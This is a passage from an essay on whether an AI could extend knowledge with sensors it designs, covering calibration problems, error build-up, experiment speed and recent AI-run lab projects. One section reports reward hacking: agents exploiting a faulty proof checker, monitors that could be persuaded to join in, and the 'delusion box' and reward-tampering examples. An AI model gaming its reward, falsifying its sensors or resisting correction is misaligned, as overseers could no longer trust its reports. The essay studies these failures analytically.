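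The program only combined types of component that people had specified, which in Bird and colleagues' comparison is like making new words from existing letters. Yet a detector that reached 3.7 times as far could register kinds of event that no instrument has recorded. Cariani's distinction between combining and creating therefore matters less to whether an AI could go beyond human knowledge than it first appears.

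### Computer-designed devices that people have built

A few computer-designed devices have been built and shown to work. In 2006, three small NASA satellites went into orbit with antennas that a genetic algorithm had designed and people had built and installed. Gregory Hornby and colleagues specified the signal the antennas had to produce, and the algorithm searched for a wire shape that would produce it. In ground tests, a pair of these antennas had an efficiency of 93 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for a pair of the conventional design. When NASA changed the planned orbit, the team ran the search again and had a new prototype in about a month.

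Krenn's group has also used computers to design quantum-optics experiments. One of its programs proposed an unexpectedly simple way to entangle two particles of light from separate sources, so that measurements of them would be linked. Physicists at Nanjing University built the arrangement and reported in 2024 that it worked. Although this was an experiment and not a sensor, it shows that a layout found by such a search can work when built with real equipment.

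Molecular sensors come closest of these cases to what the third premise requires. In 2024 Linna An and colleagues in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington described proteins that bind to chosen small molecules, including a thyroid hormone and the cancer drug methotrexate. They used deep learning to generate protein shapes with a pocket in the middle, looked for ones that fitted each molecule, and designed the surface of the pocket to hold it. They then made many of the proteins and kept the ones that bound best. They turned some of these into working sensors by splitting them into parts that come together when the molecule is present.

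The process resembles Cariani's example of antibodies, with software proposing the candidates and laboratory tests selecting among them. Many candidates had to be tested because the design step was not reliable enough to do without experiments. But a new protein is much easier to make than a new gravitational-wave detector, because laboratories can order DNA that encodes the protein and have living cells produce it, without building a new factory. Chemical sensors may therefore be one of the first areas in which an AI could repeat the loop quickly.

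### Which steps machines have done

The table shows who or what did the main steps in each case. "Assembly" means joining the parts into a working device.

| Device | Goal | Design | Fabrication of parts | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pask's dish | People | Growth under reward | People made the dish, and threads grew in it | Threads joined the electrodes |
| Evolved radio | People, for a different task | Search | People | Computer-controlled switches |
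| Glue-probe robot | People | People, with some adjustment by the robot | Robot made the probe | Robot attached the probe |
| Gravitational-wave detectors | People | Search | None yet | None yet |
| Satellite antennas | People | Search | People | People |
| Protein sensors | People | Researchers using AI | Cells in a laboratory | Proteins came together in solution |

People chose the goal in every case. The evolved radio is the closest to an exception because nobody asked for a receiver, but detecting radio waves was not a goal of the search either. A language model might now be better than a genetic algorithm at choosing what to measure, since it can read about a problem and suggest what else would be useful to measure. Judging by the research agents in the previous section, though, it would often choose badly.

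Machines have designed useful instruments, provided that people specified the purpose and a simulator or laboratory test could score the results. They have also fabricated and assembled sensor parts without a person handling each one, but only by very limited methods, such as growing iron threads or shaping glue, and the radio's parts were already on the board.

Machines can design more kinds of sensors than they can build, because fabrication limits them to particular materials and processes. A program can specify any mirror that its simulator can describe, but a robot that shapes glue can make only things that work when made of glue. An AI could get around this limit by sending its designs to human suppliers, as researchers do with DNA, though its makers, suppliers and laboratory staff would still control which new sensors it got and how soon.

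## How a system could know that a new sensor works

An AI has to calibrate a new sensor whether it builds the sensor itself or orders it from a supplier. The gas detector for tomato plants is easy to calibrate because a chemist can test it on known amounts of the gas. This kind of test isn't possible for a sensor that detects something nobody has measured before. If the first detector for an unknown kind of radiation gives a strong reading, the radiation may be there or the detector may be faulty, and there is no trusted instrument to check it against.

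### The experimenter's regress

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, described this problem in his 1985 book *Changing Order*. He had studied the dispute over the physicist Joseph Weber's 1969 announcement that gravitational waves were making his large aluminium bars vibrate. Other groups built similar bars and found nothing. To tell whose detector was better, physicists needed to know whether strong enough waves were reaching the Earth, but to find that out they needed a good detector. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. He argued that experiments alone could not break it, and that physicists settled the matter partly through social judgements about whom to believe.

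Physicists tried to calibrate the bars by feeding in electrical pulses of known strength. Weber's method of analysis detected these pulses less well than his rivals' method, but he replied that real waves might have a different shape. Collins argues that using a calibration pulse as a stand-in assumes that it resembles a signal nobody has yet detected.

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, answered that Weber's critics had ordinary scientific reasons for rejecting his claim. Weber once reported that his bar and another laboratory's had responded at the same moments. But the laboratories had recorded the time in different time zones, so the signals he had matched were about four hours apart. An analysis that finds matches where there should be none is unreliable, whether or not gravitational waves exist. Franklin is right that physicists can sometimes show that a detector is bad without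 knowing what a good one would read, but it is harder to show that a detector is good.

### How thermometers became trustworthy

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher of science Hasok Chang explains how people solved a similar circular problem. A mercury thermometer with evenly spaced marks is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it warms, but nobody could check this without already having an accurate thermometer.

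People first judged temperature by touch. They accepted early devices that showed only whether one thing was hotter than another, because the devices mostly agreed with touch. Then they began to trust the devices more than touch. Lukewarm water, for example, feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, while a device gives the same reading each time.

To put numbers on the scale, instrument makers needed fixed points, such as the boiling point of water. But that temperature varies with the air pressure, the vessel and the air dissolved in the water, so they had to learn how to keep it steady. Even then, thermometers that matched at 0 and 100 degrees gave different readings in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50, one filled with alcohol read about 44 and one filled with water about 26.

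In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same kind with each other. Mercury thermometers made of different types of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while thermometers containing different amounts of air agreed closely. He chose air as the standard without relying on any theory of heat.

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People begin with a standard they know to be imperfect and use it to develop a better one, which then corrects the first. An AI could copy Regnault's test by building several detectors that differ in ways that shouldn't matter and checking whether they agree. But detectors can agree and still be wrong, as ten bathroom scales with the same misprinted dial would be. The process also needs a starting point that is roughly right, as touch was for temperature. It can be slow, too. Regnault did his work more than two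 centuries after the first thermometers were made.

### A loose cable

Repeating a measurement may not reveal a fault either. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration, which ran a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, announced that neutrinos had apparently travelled faster than light. Neutrinos are particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, and these had come from the CERN laboratory, 730 kilometres away. They seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) before light would have. The physicists had timed about 16,000 neutrinos and estimated their total uncertainty at about 10 nanoseconds.

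They repeated the experiment that autumn with much shorter bursts of neutrinos but the same timing equipment. The shorter bursts removed one suspected source of error, and the result was almost the same. Over the winter, they found that an optical fibre carrying the time from a GPS receiver to the detector's main clock was not fully plugged in. The loose connection delayed the time signal by about 73 nanoseconds, which made the neutrinos look early. A separate fault in the clock had partly hidden the error by shifting the result about 15 nanoseconds the other way.

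Old data from a neighbouring detector confirmed the explanation. Particles from cosmic rays sometimes pass through both detectors, and their recorded arrival times showed that OPERA's clock had been off by about 73 nanoseconds from 2008 until late 2011. In 2012 other experiments at Gran Sasso timed neutrinos from CERN and found no sign that they were faster than light, and OPERA's corrected result agreed.

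Physicists had good reason to doubt the result before anyone checked the cable. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away had reached Earth within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years earlier. Those neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's, so the comparison was not conclusive, but it came from different instruments and did not depend on OPERA's clock.

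### The A-Lab dispute

At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, the problem was how software interpreted the readings. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, published in *Nature* in November 2023, described the laboratory's A-Lab, in which robots mixed powders, heated them and measured the products. According to Chemistry World (2024), the A-Lab team reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days.

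The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter from the regularly spaced atoms in a crystal and produce peaks at particular angles, a pattern that helps identify the crystal. The laboratory had no measured patterns for its targets, so the team simulated them from calculated structures. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023, corrected version) reports that machine-learning models estimated which crystals a powder contained and how much of each. Another program checked the answer by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystals until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. If the target made up less than half of the powder, the result guided the choice of the next recipe, so a wrong analysis could also misdirect later experiments.

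Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon criticised the analysis on the social network X. He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others to re-examine the 43 products that the team had claimed as full or partial successes. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), they concluded that none of the products was new. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 claimed full successes.

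| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The model fits the measured pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted | 8 |
| No evidence for the predicted arrangement of atoms, and a known compound has a more random one | 24 |
| The compound was identified correctly but was already known | 3 |

The most common problem was that the calculations behind the predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal, while in real crystals two metals often share the same positions at random. Many of the A-Lab's "new" compounds were ordered versions of compounds chemists already knew in the random form. Five of them were probably relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

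One of those five contains tin and antimony, whose atoms have nearly the same number of electrons and so scatter X-rays in nearly the same way. The calculated patterns of its tidy and random forms are therefore almost identical, and better software could have done little to distinguish the two forms using the X-ray pattern alone. Leeman and colleagues also criticised the A-Lab for looking for evidence that the target was present without checking whether known compounds could explain the same pattern.

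Gerbrand Ceder, one of the leaders of the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the results. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, the data supported the claim that the products contained the right ingredients. These data do not answer the main objection, because the tidy and random forms have the same ingredients. Ceder accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

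Szymanski and colleagues later corrected the article and removed "novel" from its title. They now claim 36 successes from 57 targets (not the same 36 compounds as in the table) and describe four others as inconclusive from X-ray data alone. They call the targets "new to the lab", meaning absent from the data used to train the lab's recipe software, and they count partly random forms as successes. They also refined every pattern by hand, and report that they could not fit any of the 36 satisfactorily without including the target. A summary line on the article still gives the old figures.

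The correction largely withdraws the claim of discovery but still states that the laboratory usually made what it was meant to make. Leeman and colleagues' criticism of the poor fits casts doubt on some of those successes too, although they worked from graphs in the published article and do not present their own fits as definitive.

Ceder and two other members of the A-Lab team have since helped develop a more cautious program. It searches through combinations of known crystals and reports every combination that fits well (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, *Dara*, 2025). If several do, choosing between them takes an expert or a different kind of measurement. Similar problems continue elsewhere. *Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning* (2026) describes unexplained peaks as a bottleneck that still requires manual work.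 Microsoft presented a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen as a novel material predicted by its program MatterGen, but Juelsholt, in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, found that it was a known compound with a random arrangement of metals.

### How errors build up

Human readers caught the A-Lab's mistakes. If an AI had used the unchecked results to design its next instrument, and then used that instrument to design another, the mistakes could have spread from one to the next. This is the fragility argument against an AI that learns mainly from its own equipment.

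Suppose a result takes 100 steps, each step is 99 per cent reliable, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance that every step is correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Now suppose the system checks each step and repeats it if the check finds a mistake.

| Checks on each step | Mistakes that remain per step | Chance that all 100 steps are correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% |
| One that catches 90% of mistakes | 0.1% | 90% |
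| Two such checks, independent of each other | 0.01% | 99% |
| Two such checks that miss the same mistakes | 0.1% | 90% |

A second check helps only if it catches mistakes that the first one misses. Errors in the same direction cause a similar problem when an AI calibrates each new instrument against the one before. Over 100 instruments, random errors of 0.1 per cent each time partly cancel, and the last instrument is typically off by about 1 per cent. If every error is in the same direction, the last one is off by more than 10 per cent.

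A project by Google and Molecule.one shows how a shared mistake can affect many experiments. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that an AI system planned 384 experiments and a robotic laboratory carried them out. Almost all failed because they included the same two incompatible ingredients. Neither the AI nor the chemists who had adjusted the plan noticed this beforehand, and the chemists found the cause afterwards. One experiment had left out the problem ingredient, and it worked.

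AutoLabs writes instructions for a laboratory robot and checks its own plans. Its developers told R&D World that they pass each plan back to a language model with a list of things to verify (*PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*). This catches some mistakes, but a language model may well overlook the same things when checking a plan as when writing it. A person also reviews the plan before the robot starts.

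### Learning from one's own output

The best-known experiments on accumulating error use text. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on text from the previous one. Rare words and facts disappeared first, because a limited sample often leaves them out. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. They called this decline model collapse. It was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original data in every round.

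Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in the same year why it matters whether developers keep the old data. They analysed a simple case in which each generation fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation's output replaces the previous data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after 100 generations it is 100 times as large. If new output is added to the old data, the error never exceeds

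1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times its original size. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with language and image models.

These results weaken the fragility argument, since an AI could keep its old measurements. A working sensor also brings in new information from the world, unlike a model's own text. But old measurements help only if they are right, and an AI that kept all of OPERA's early timings would also keep the 73-nanosecond error.

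### When the system can influence its own score

An AI that tries many sensor designs also needs a test to choose among them. A test that wrongly passes 5 per cent of useless designs will pass about 50 out of every 1,000. The evolved radio scored highly because its test had this kind of flaw. Genewein and colleagues use the term "Evaluation Problem" for the general difficulty of making tests that cover a wide range of abilities, keep working once AI exceeds human performance, and can't be easily exploited. They point out that automatic tests mostly check for behaviour their makers anticipated, while a large group of AI agents is good at finding behaviour that nobody anticipated.

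They suggest rewarding progress on open-ended goals such as scientific discovery, which would be harder to fake but would provide infrequent and noisy feedback. They also suggest having AI systems watch each other. When agents exploited the faulty proof checker described earlier, others in the group objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. But the objectors had no power to stop the cheating, and Genewein and colleagues warn that such monitors could be persuaded to join in.

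A system that receives its reward through its own sensors may have a reason to falsify their readings. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent change its observations before it receives them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the box as a function d: O → O, which takes any observation and returns one the agent chooses. If the highest possible reward is 1, the agent can use the box to receive 1 at every step, while it expects to average less without it. An agent that cares only about reward will therefore use the box. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments look formal but are not complete proofs.

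In the simplest case, described in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an agent alters its reward sensor so that it always reports 1. In an example from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, so it stops driving.

Ring and Orseau thought that an agent rewarded for predicting its observations would also use the box, because the box can make them perfectly predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge would not consistently use it, which is encouraging for a system meant to do science. But much depends on how its designers define knowledge. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an agent that seeks unpredictable observations gets distracted by noise, so it might keep using a broken detector that produced only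 static. An agent that seeks observations that help it decide between theories does not have this weakness, though a faulty sensor could still mislead it.

The delusion box is a thought experiment about idealised agents, and real AI systems may not pursue reward so single-mindedly. A system that did, and could falsify its own readings, would have little reason to learn about the outside world. Its knowledge would be less likely to grow at a runaway pace, but it could still be dangerous if it tried to stop people from correcting the readings.

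### What could supply independent checks

Human science has the same problems and still advances. People also use older instruments to build new ones, and scientists can gain money and fame from mistaken results. This is a good argument against the claim that a system could never learn from sensors it had built. It is weaker support for the fourth premise, that an AI could do this quickly and with little outside help. In the cases above, most corrections came from rival groups, neighbouring experiments or outside experts, and they often took months or years.

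Even measurements by separate groups of scientists are not always independent. The physicist Richard Feynman recounted that Robert Millikan's early measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low, and that later results rose only gradually to the correct value. He thought physicists had looked harder for mistakes when their results were far from Millikan's.

LIGO, the gravitational-wave detector, is a good example of how to check a new kind of sensor. Its staff push the mirrors by known amounts with laser light and check that the detector registers the movement. They compare two detectors about 3,000 kilometres apart, so a passing lorry cannot affect both. In 2010 a few members secretly added a false signal, and their colleagues spent months analysing it before learning that it was a test. In 2017 a satellite recorded a burst of gamma rays 1.7 seconds after LIGO registered gravitational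 waves from two colliding neutron stars, and telescopes then found the glow of the collision.

A single AI could do much of this itself. It could build two detectors in different places, and one part of the system could add a false signal to the data without informing another. It could also build both a gravitational-wave detector and a gamma-ray detector. The same fault is unlikely to affect a moving mirror and a crystal that flashes when gamma rays hit it, even if they have the same maker. Even such different instruments could falsely agree if one mistake made both readings wrong, which could happen if the AI used the same clock, analysis software or mistaken theory for both.

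Instruments and records that people made before the AI existed would help check a new sensor, because the AI's own mistakes could not have affected them. AI systems that other developers trained on different data might also help, though less if they had all learned from the same textbooks. Neither helps much with a property that nobody has measured before, unless it affects something that older instruments can detect.

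The AI could also act on the sensor's readings and see whether doing so helps. Suppose a new detector is meant to show which tomato plants are infected before anyone can see damage. The AI could remove the plants it flags from half of its greenhouses, chosen at random, remove the same number of randomly chosen plants from the others, and count the healthy plants at the end of the season. If the first group did clearly better, the detector would be picking up something useful about the disease, even if nobody yet knew what.

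## How fast experiments can run

A greenhouse test of a new detector takes a season because tomato plants need about two months to go from seedling to ripe fruit. An AI could plan the test in a second but would still have to wait for the plants. People who doubt the fourth premise, that an AI could learn fast enough to outpace humans, often have delays like this in mind. Some of these delays are much easier to shorten than others.

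### What makes an experiment slow

Plant growth is part of the process under study, but it is seldom the only delay. Before the experiment starts, somebody has to raise the seedlings and infect them. The detector may take an hour for each reading. Because plants differ, a laboratory with only two greenhouses may have to repeat the test the next season to get a clear answer. If the result raises a new question, such as whether removing infected plants a week earlier would save more of the others, the experiment to answer it cannot begin until the first one ends.

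A time floor is the shortest time a step can take, no matter how much thought goes into it. The infection and the growth of the plants both have one. Preparation and measurement usually take much longer than their floors because they depend on how many people and machines are free. Repeating an experiment doesn't raise the floor if the laboratory can run all the copies at once. But when each experiment depends on the result of the last, the floors add up, so five experiments with two-month floors take at least ten months.

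The minimum time for an experiment also depends on the method, so the time a reaction takes in a flask may not be the fastest possible. Making the painkiller ibuprofen in ordinary flasks takes hours. In 2015 the chemists David Snead and Timothy Jamison at MIT made and purified it in three minutes by pumping the ingredients through narrow tubes. The tubes lose heat quickly, so the chemists could use conditions that would be hard to control in a flask.

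### How long real experiments take

Experiments on living cells are harder to speed up. For decades the US National Cancer Institute screened possible drugs on 60 types of human cancer cell. Each test gave the cells a day to settle and then exposed them to the drug for two days. Depending on the type, the cells take about 17 to 80 hours to divide, so a much shorter test would miss a drug that works by stopping division.

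Studies of ageing take longer still. In 2009 a group of American laboratories reported that the drug rapamycin extended the lives of mice, even when they were first given it at 600 days old. Among females, the age by which 90 per cent had died rose from 1,094 to 1,245 days. Lifespan studies in longer-lived animals can take up most of a scientist's career. The University of Wisconsin began feeding some rhesus monkeys a restricted diet in 1989 and reported a clear survival benefit in 2014.

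Clinical trials vary greatly in length. Pfizer and BioNTech began the main trial of their Covid-19 vaccine on 27 July 2020 and announced the first result 15 weeks later. Volunteers received two doses three weeks apart, and the main analysis counted infections from a week after the second dose. The trial of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab took two years to recruit 1,795 patients and another 18 months to treat the last of them.

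A particle collision in the Large Hadron Collider is over in far less than a billionth of a second, but building the machine and finding the Higgs boson with it took years. CERN's council approved the collider in December 1994, it first circulated a beam in September 2008, and physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in July 2012. They also needed an enormous number of collisions, because only about one in several billion produces a Higgs boson.

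| Experiment | Time taken | Time floor | Main other delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen in narrow tubes | 3 minutes | The reactions, at most 3 minutes | Purification |
| Drug test on cancer cells | About 3 days | Cell division, 17 to 80 hours | Preparing and measuring the cells |
| Rapamycin in mice | More than 3 years | The lifespan of a mouse | Few |
| Covid-19 vaccine trial | 15 weeks to first result | 4 weeks from first dose to first countable infection | Recruitment and waiting for infections |
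| Lecanemab trial | 3½ years | Probably several months, because the disease progresses slowly | Recruitment |
| Search for the Higgs boson | 17½ years | A tiny fraction of a second per collision | Construction, repairs and repetition |

These times don't include most of the earlier work. For example, chemists took far longer than three minutes to develop the ibuprofen method, and the drugs and the vaccine had already gone through laboratory tests and smaller trials.

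### The embodied bottleneck

Genewein and colleagues use the term "embodied bottleneck" for the need to check new concepts against physical reality before they can improve predictions about the world. An AI might propose biological mechanisms or laws of physics very quickly, but it would have to wait for experiments to confirm them. Chemical reactions and the movement of matter take time, and living things and the weather are too complex to simulate precisely for long.

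In their account, the bottleneck matters most if the abstraction barrier forces AI to form its own concepts from sensor data. They also note that adding thousands of artificial researchers speeds up only the thinking, and that whether experiments benefit too depends on the field. The durations above support this. More thought might take years off building the next collider if it led to a simpler design, but it would barely shorten a study that follows mice until they die of old age.

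Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel answered this kind of argument optimistically in 2011. They accept that some experiments may be impossible to hurry, just as nine women cannot produce a baby in one month, but they think nobody can tell in advance which ones. For example, a researcher studying how to make computer chips may seem to have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow, but a cleverer researcher might get the same information from a few tiny, quick experiments.

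Testing small samples could well work for part of the problem. A small sample might show how impurities enter a growing crystal. But some defects come from temperature differences across a large crystal, so finding out whether a two-metre crystal will be free of defects eventually requires growing a large one.

Loosemore and Goertzel also argue more generally that experiments could probably run faster. Laboratories want more good scientists than they can find or afford, and the two writers say it would be a strange coincidence if they had also reached the highest possible speed for experiments. They add that companies complain about the cost and shortage of research staff, not about how slowly natural processes run.

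This makes it likely that many experiments could run faster, but not that they could run a thousand times faster. The length of a trial also seems to affect which questions drug companies try to answer at all. The economists Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found in 2015 that companies run fewer trials for cancers that patients survive for longer, where researchers have to wait longer to count deaths. They also found more research on cancers for which regulators accept an earlier sign that a treatment works.

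### Ways to get results faster

The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists several ways a fast thinker could spend less time waiting. Such a thinker could find a faster test, run many tests in parallel, combine several tests in one or build better equipment. It could also avoid a test altogether, which the supplement illustrates with Einstein.

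A faster test would help most with ageing studies and long clinical trials. If a blood test could show after a month whether a drug was slowing ageing, researchers would not need to wait for the mice to die. But they would first need to know whether they could trust the blood test. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because people with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. When researchers compared two of these drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo. An AI would need at least one slow study, or good records from earlier ones, before it could rely on a fast substitute.

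Parallel tests help when the delay comes from repetition. In the vaccine trial, doubling the number of volunteers would have roughly halved the wait for enough infections, but nothing would have shortened the four weeks before infections could be counted. Parallel tests would do little to speed up the ageing study, because a larger group of mice takes just as long to grow old. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest replacing one reliable test with many quick, less reliable ones. If a quick test is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority result of five such tests is right about 94 per cent of the time, provided their errors are independent.

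Combining tests yields more information from each repetition. Suppose an AI has 80 tomato plants and wants to test a fertiliser, a lamp and a watering schedule. If it splits the plants among three separate experiments, each compares about 13 treated plants with 13 others. If it instead assigns ten plants to each of the eight possible combinations, it can compare 40 plants with 40 for every treatment. Biologists combine tests on a much larger scale. In 2022 Joseph Replogle and colleagues reported turning down nearly 10,000 genes in pooled cultures of human cells, usually one gene per cell, and measuring the effects in more than 2.5 million cells. The results of combined tests are harder to untangle, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the extra analysis is worthwhile for something that thinks quickly. Combining tests is most useful with cells and chemicals, and less so in clinical trials,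 where combining untested drugs could harm patients.

Better equipment can remove delays in preparation and measurement, and sometimes shortens the minimum time a process takes, as it did with ibuprofen. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that orders a single bacterium carrying the genetic code for every drug it wants to test, instead of ordering each one separately. They also imagine a bacterium that takes instructions by radio, so the AI wouldn't have to wait for people to carry them out. The second idea has some basis, since biologists have been able to control genes in bacteria with coloured light since 2005. But the bacteria would still need time to grow and make the drugs, and the AI would still have to find out what each drug did to a patient.

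### The Human Genome Project

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of people removing bottlenecks is the Human Genome Project, which set out to read all the DNA in a human cell. They say people expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. They add that most of the mapping happened in the last two years, with better methods and equipment.

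The main figures are right. The Human Genome Project began in October 1990 with a target date of 2005, and its leaders declared it complete in April 2003. The US National Human Genome Research Institute puts the cost at about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. The claim about the last two years is less accurate. The laboratories produced most of a rough draft in about 15 months, and it covered about 90 per cent of the genome by June 2000, almost three years before the project ended. Only about a quarter was in finished, highly accurate form at that point, so the claim is more accurate if "mapped" means finished.

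At the peak of the Human Genome Project, laboratories were reading about 1,000 letters of DNA per second. They reached this speed partly because a new sequencing machine needed much less human attention, and partly because competition from a private company, Celera, pushed the public project to hurry. But reading DNA is unusually easy to speed up, because laboratories can cut a genome into millions of pieces and read them in any order, and no piece takes long. The project is a good model for other work that divides in this way, such as testing thousands of chemical mixtures, but not for an ageing study, which has to wait for its subjects to age.

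The genome declared complete in 2003 also left out about 8 per cent of the DNA, mostly long repetitive stretches. The machines read short fragments, and too many fragments from those stretches looked alike for anyone to work out where they belonged. More measurements of the same kind would not have filled the gaps. Scientists published the rest in 2022, after new machines could read much longer pieces.

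### How a self-driving laboratory chooses

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and the results guide the next choice. Automation mainly shortens preparation and the pauses between experiments. It can also reduce the number of experiments needed if the software chooses well.

Suppose such a laboratory wants to find the temperature at which a reaction gives the highest yield. After a few trials, the software fits a statistical model that predicts the yield at each untested temperature and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. A common rule gives each option the score

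score = μ + k × σ

where μ is the predicted yield, σ is the uncertainty and k sets how much the software values trying something unfamiliar.

| Temperature | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Score if k = 0 | Score if k = 1 | Score if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80°C | 60% | 6 | 60 | 66 | 78 |
| 95°C | 62% | 2 | 62 | 64 | 68 |
| 120°C | 50% | 10 | 50 | 60 | 80 |

With k at 0, the software picks 95°C, which has the highest predicted yield but would provide little new information. With k at 1 it picks 80°C, and with k at 3 it picks 120°C, where the prediction is less certain. Suppose it tries 80°C and the yield is 71 per cent. The model's predictions for nearby temperatures then rise and become more certain, and the software recalculates the scores.

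If each reaction takes six hours, 24 reactions run one after another take six days. Running them in three batches of eight takes 18 hours, but the software can use earlier results to choose the next reactions only twice. A laboratory with plenty of robots will usually prefer the batches, even though it may need more reactions in total to find the best temperature.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

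One of the clearest recent gains in speed came from taking measurements while reactions are still running. Many self-driving chemistry laboratories send ingredients through a tube and wait for each reaction to finish before taking a reading. In July 2025, Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University described a system that keeps changing the mixture as it flows and takes a reading every half second. It collected at least ten times as much data in the same time while searching for ways to make quantum dots, tiny crystals used in displays. People still chose the material and built the equipment.

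Language models have begun to choose experiments too. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a project in which GPT-5 looked for a cheaper mixture of cell parts and chemicals for making proteins without living cells. GPT-5 proposed the mixtures, Ginkgo's robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. Over six rounds the project tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making a standard protein by 40 per cent compared with the best published method. People set the goal, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and improved some of the procedures.

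Once GPT-5 had access to the web and relevant papers, it took three rounds and about two months to beat the published method, or roughly 20 days per round. These reactions usually finish within a day, so most of the time was spent on something other than the chemistry, and better automation could probably shorten it a lot. The result covers only one protein, and with so many mixtures, a simpler search program might also have done well.

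In another test, GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard method for copying DNA in bacteria, and scientists at the company Red Queen Bio tried them. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that the best combination of changes worked 79 times as well as the original method. People did most of the laboratory work, so the AI contributed ideas but did not make the lab work faster.

Anthropic has tested whether its models can design proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that more than 20 per cent of the designs by Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 worked, across 15 targets. For individual targets the figure ranged from zero to 90 per cent. People did little after writing the first prompt. The newsletter The Rundown AI gives the overall range as 22 to 35 per cent, compared with a typical rate that Anthropic puts at 10 to 15 per cent.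 It also reports that two outside companies made and measured the proteins.

A higher success rate reduces the number of experiments needed, but not necessarily the time. If 10 per cent of designs work, a laboratory has to test 29 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. If 30 per cent work, it has to test only nine. But a laboratory that can test 29 designs at the same time gets its answer equally quickly in either case. Better designs save time when they spare the laboratory a second round of tests.

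The Rundown AI also reports that Claude Opus 5 worked out the purity of one sample from raw instrument files in 19 minutes, while the laboratory's own report took four days. Four days was clearly not the minimum time needed. AI may speed up experiments soonest by cutting delays like this, since that doesn't require changing the chemistry or the biology.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery from the biology laboratory it had set up that spring. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Scientists had earlier turned CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, into a tool for editing genes. Researchers told Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that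 copies RNA into DNA.

About 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidates down to 20 (Goel, 2026, *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*). One agent noticed evenly spaced repeats and a gene of unknown function next to the gene for an already known enzyme, which comes from a virus that infects bacteria. Anthropic named this arrangement ART. Its first laboratory tests showed that the repeats produce a series of short RNA molecules, as the repeats in CRISPR do.

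Anthropic estimates that the search would have taken an expert weeks or months. But nobody at the company yet knows what ART does, and human scientists carried out all the experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Other scientists had not reviewed the results when Anthropic published them. The 21-hour search was a small part of a project that ran for months and has not yet answered its most important question. The search also needed no new sensor, because other people had already sequenced the DNA and published the data.

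A group at the University of Copenhagen then said it had been studying the same system for four years and had shared its work with Claude (*Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The Irish Times, 2026). Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist in the group, told elDiarioAR that his team had identified and characterised these sequences in 2022 but had not published them (*Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*). He also disputes the comparison with CRISPR.

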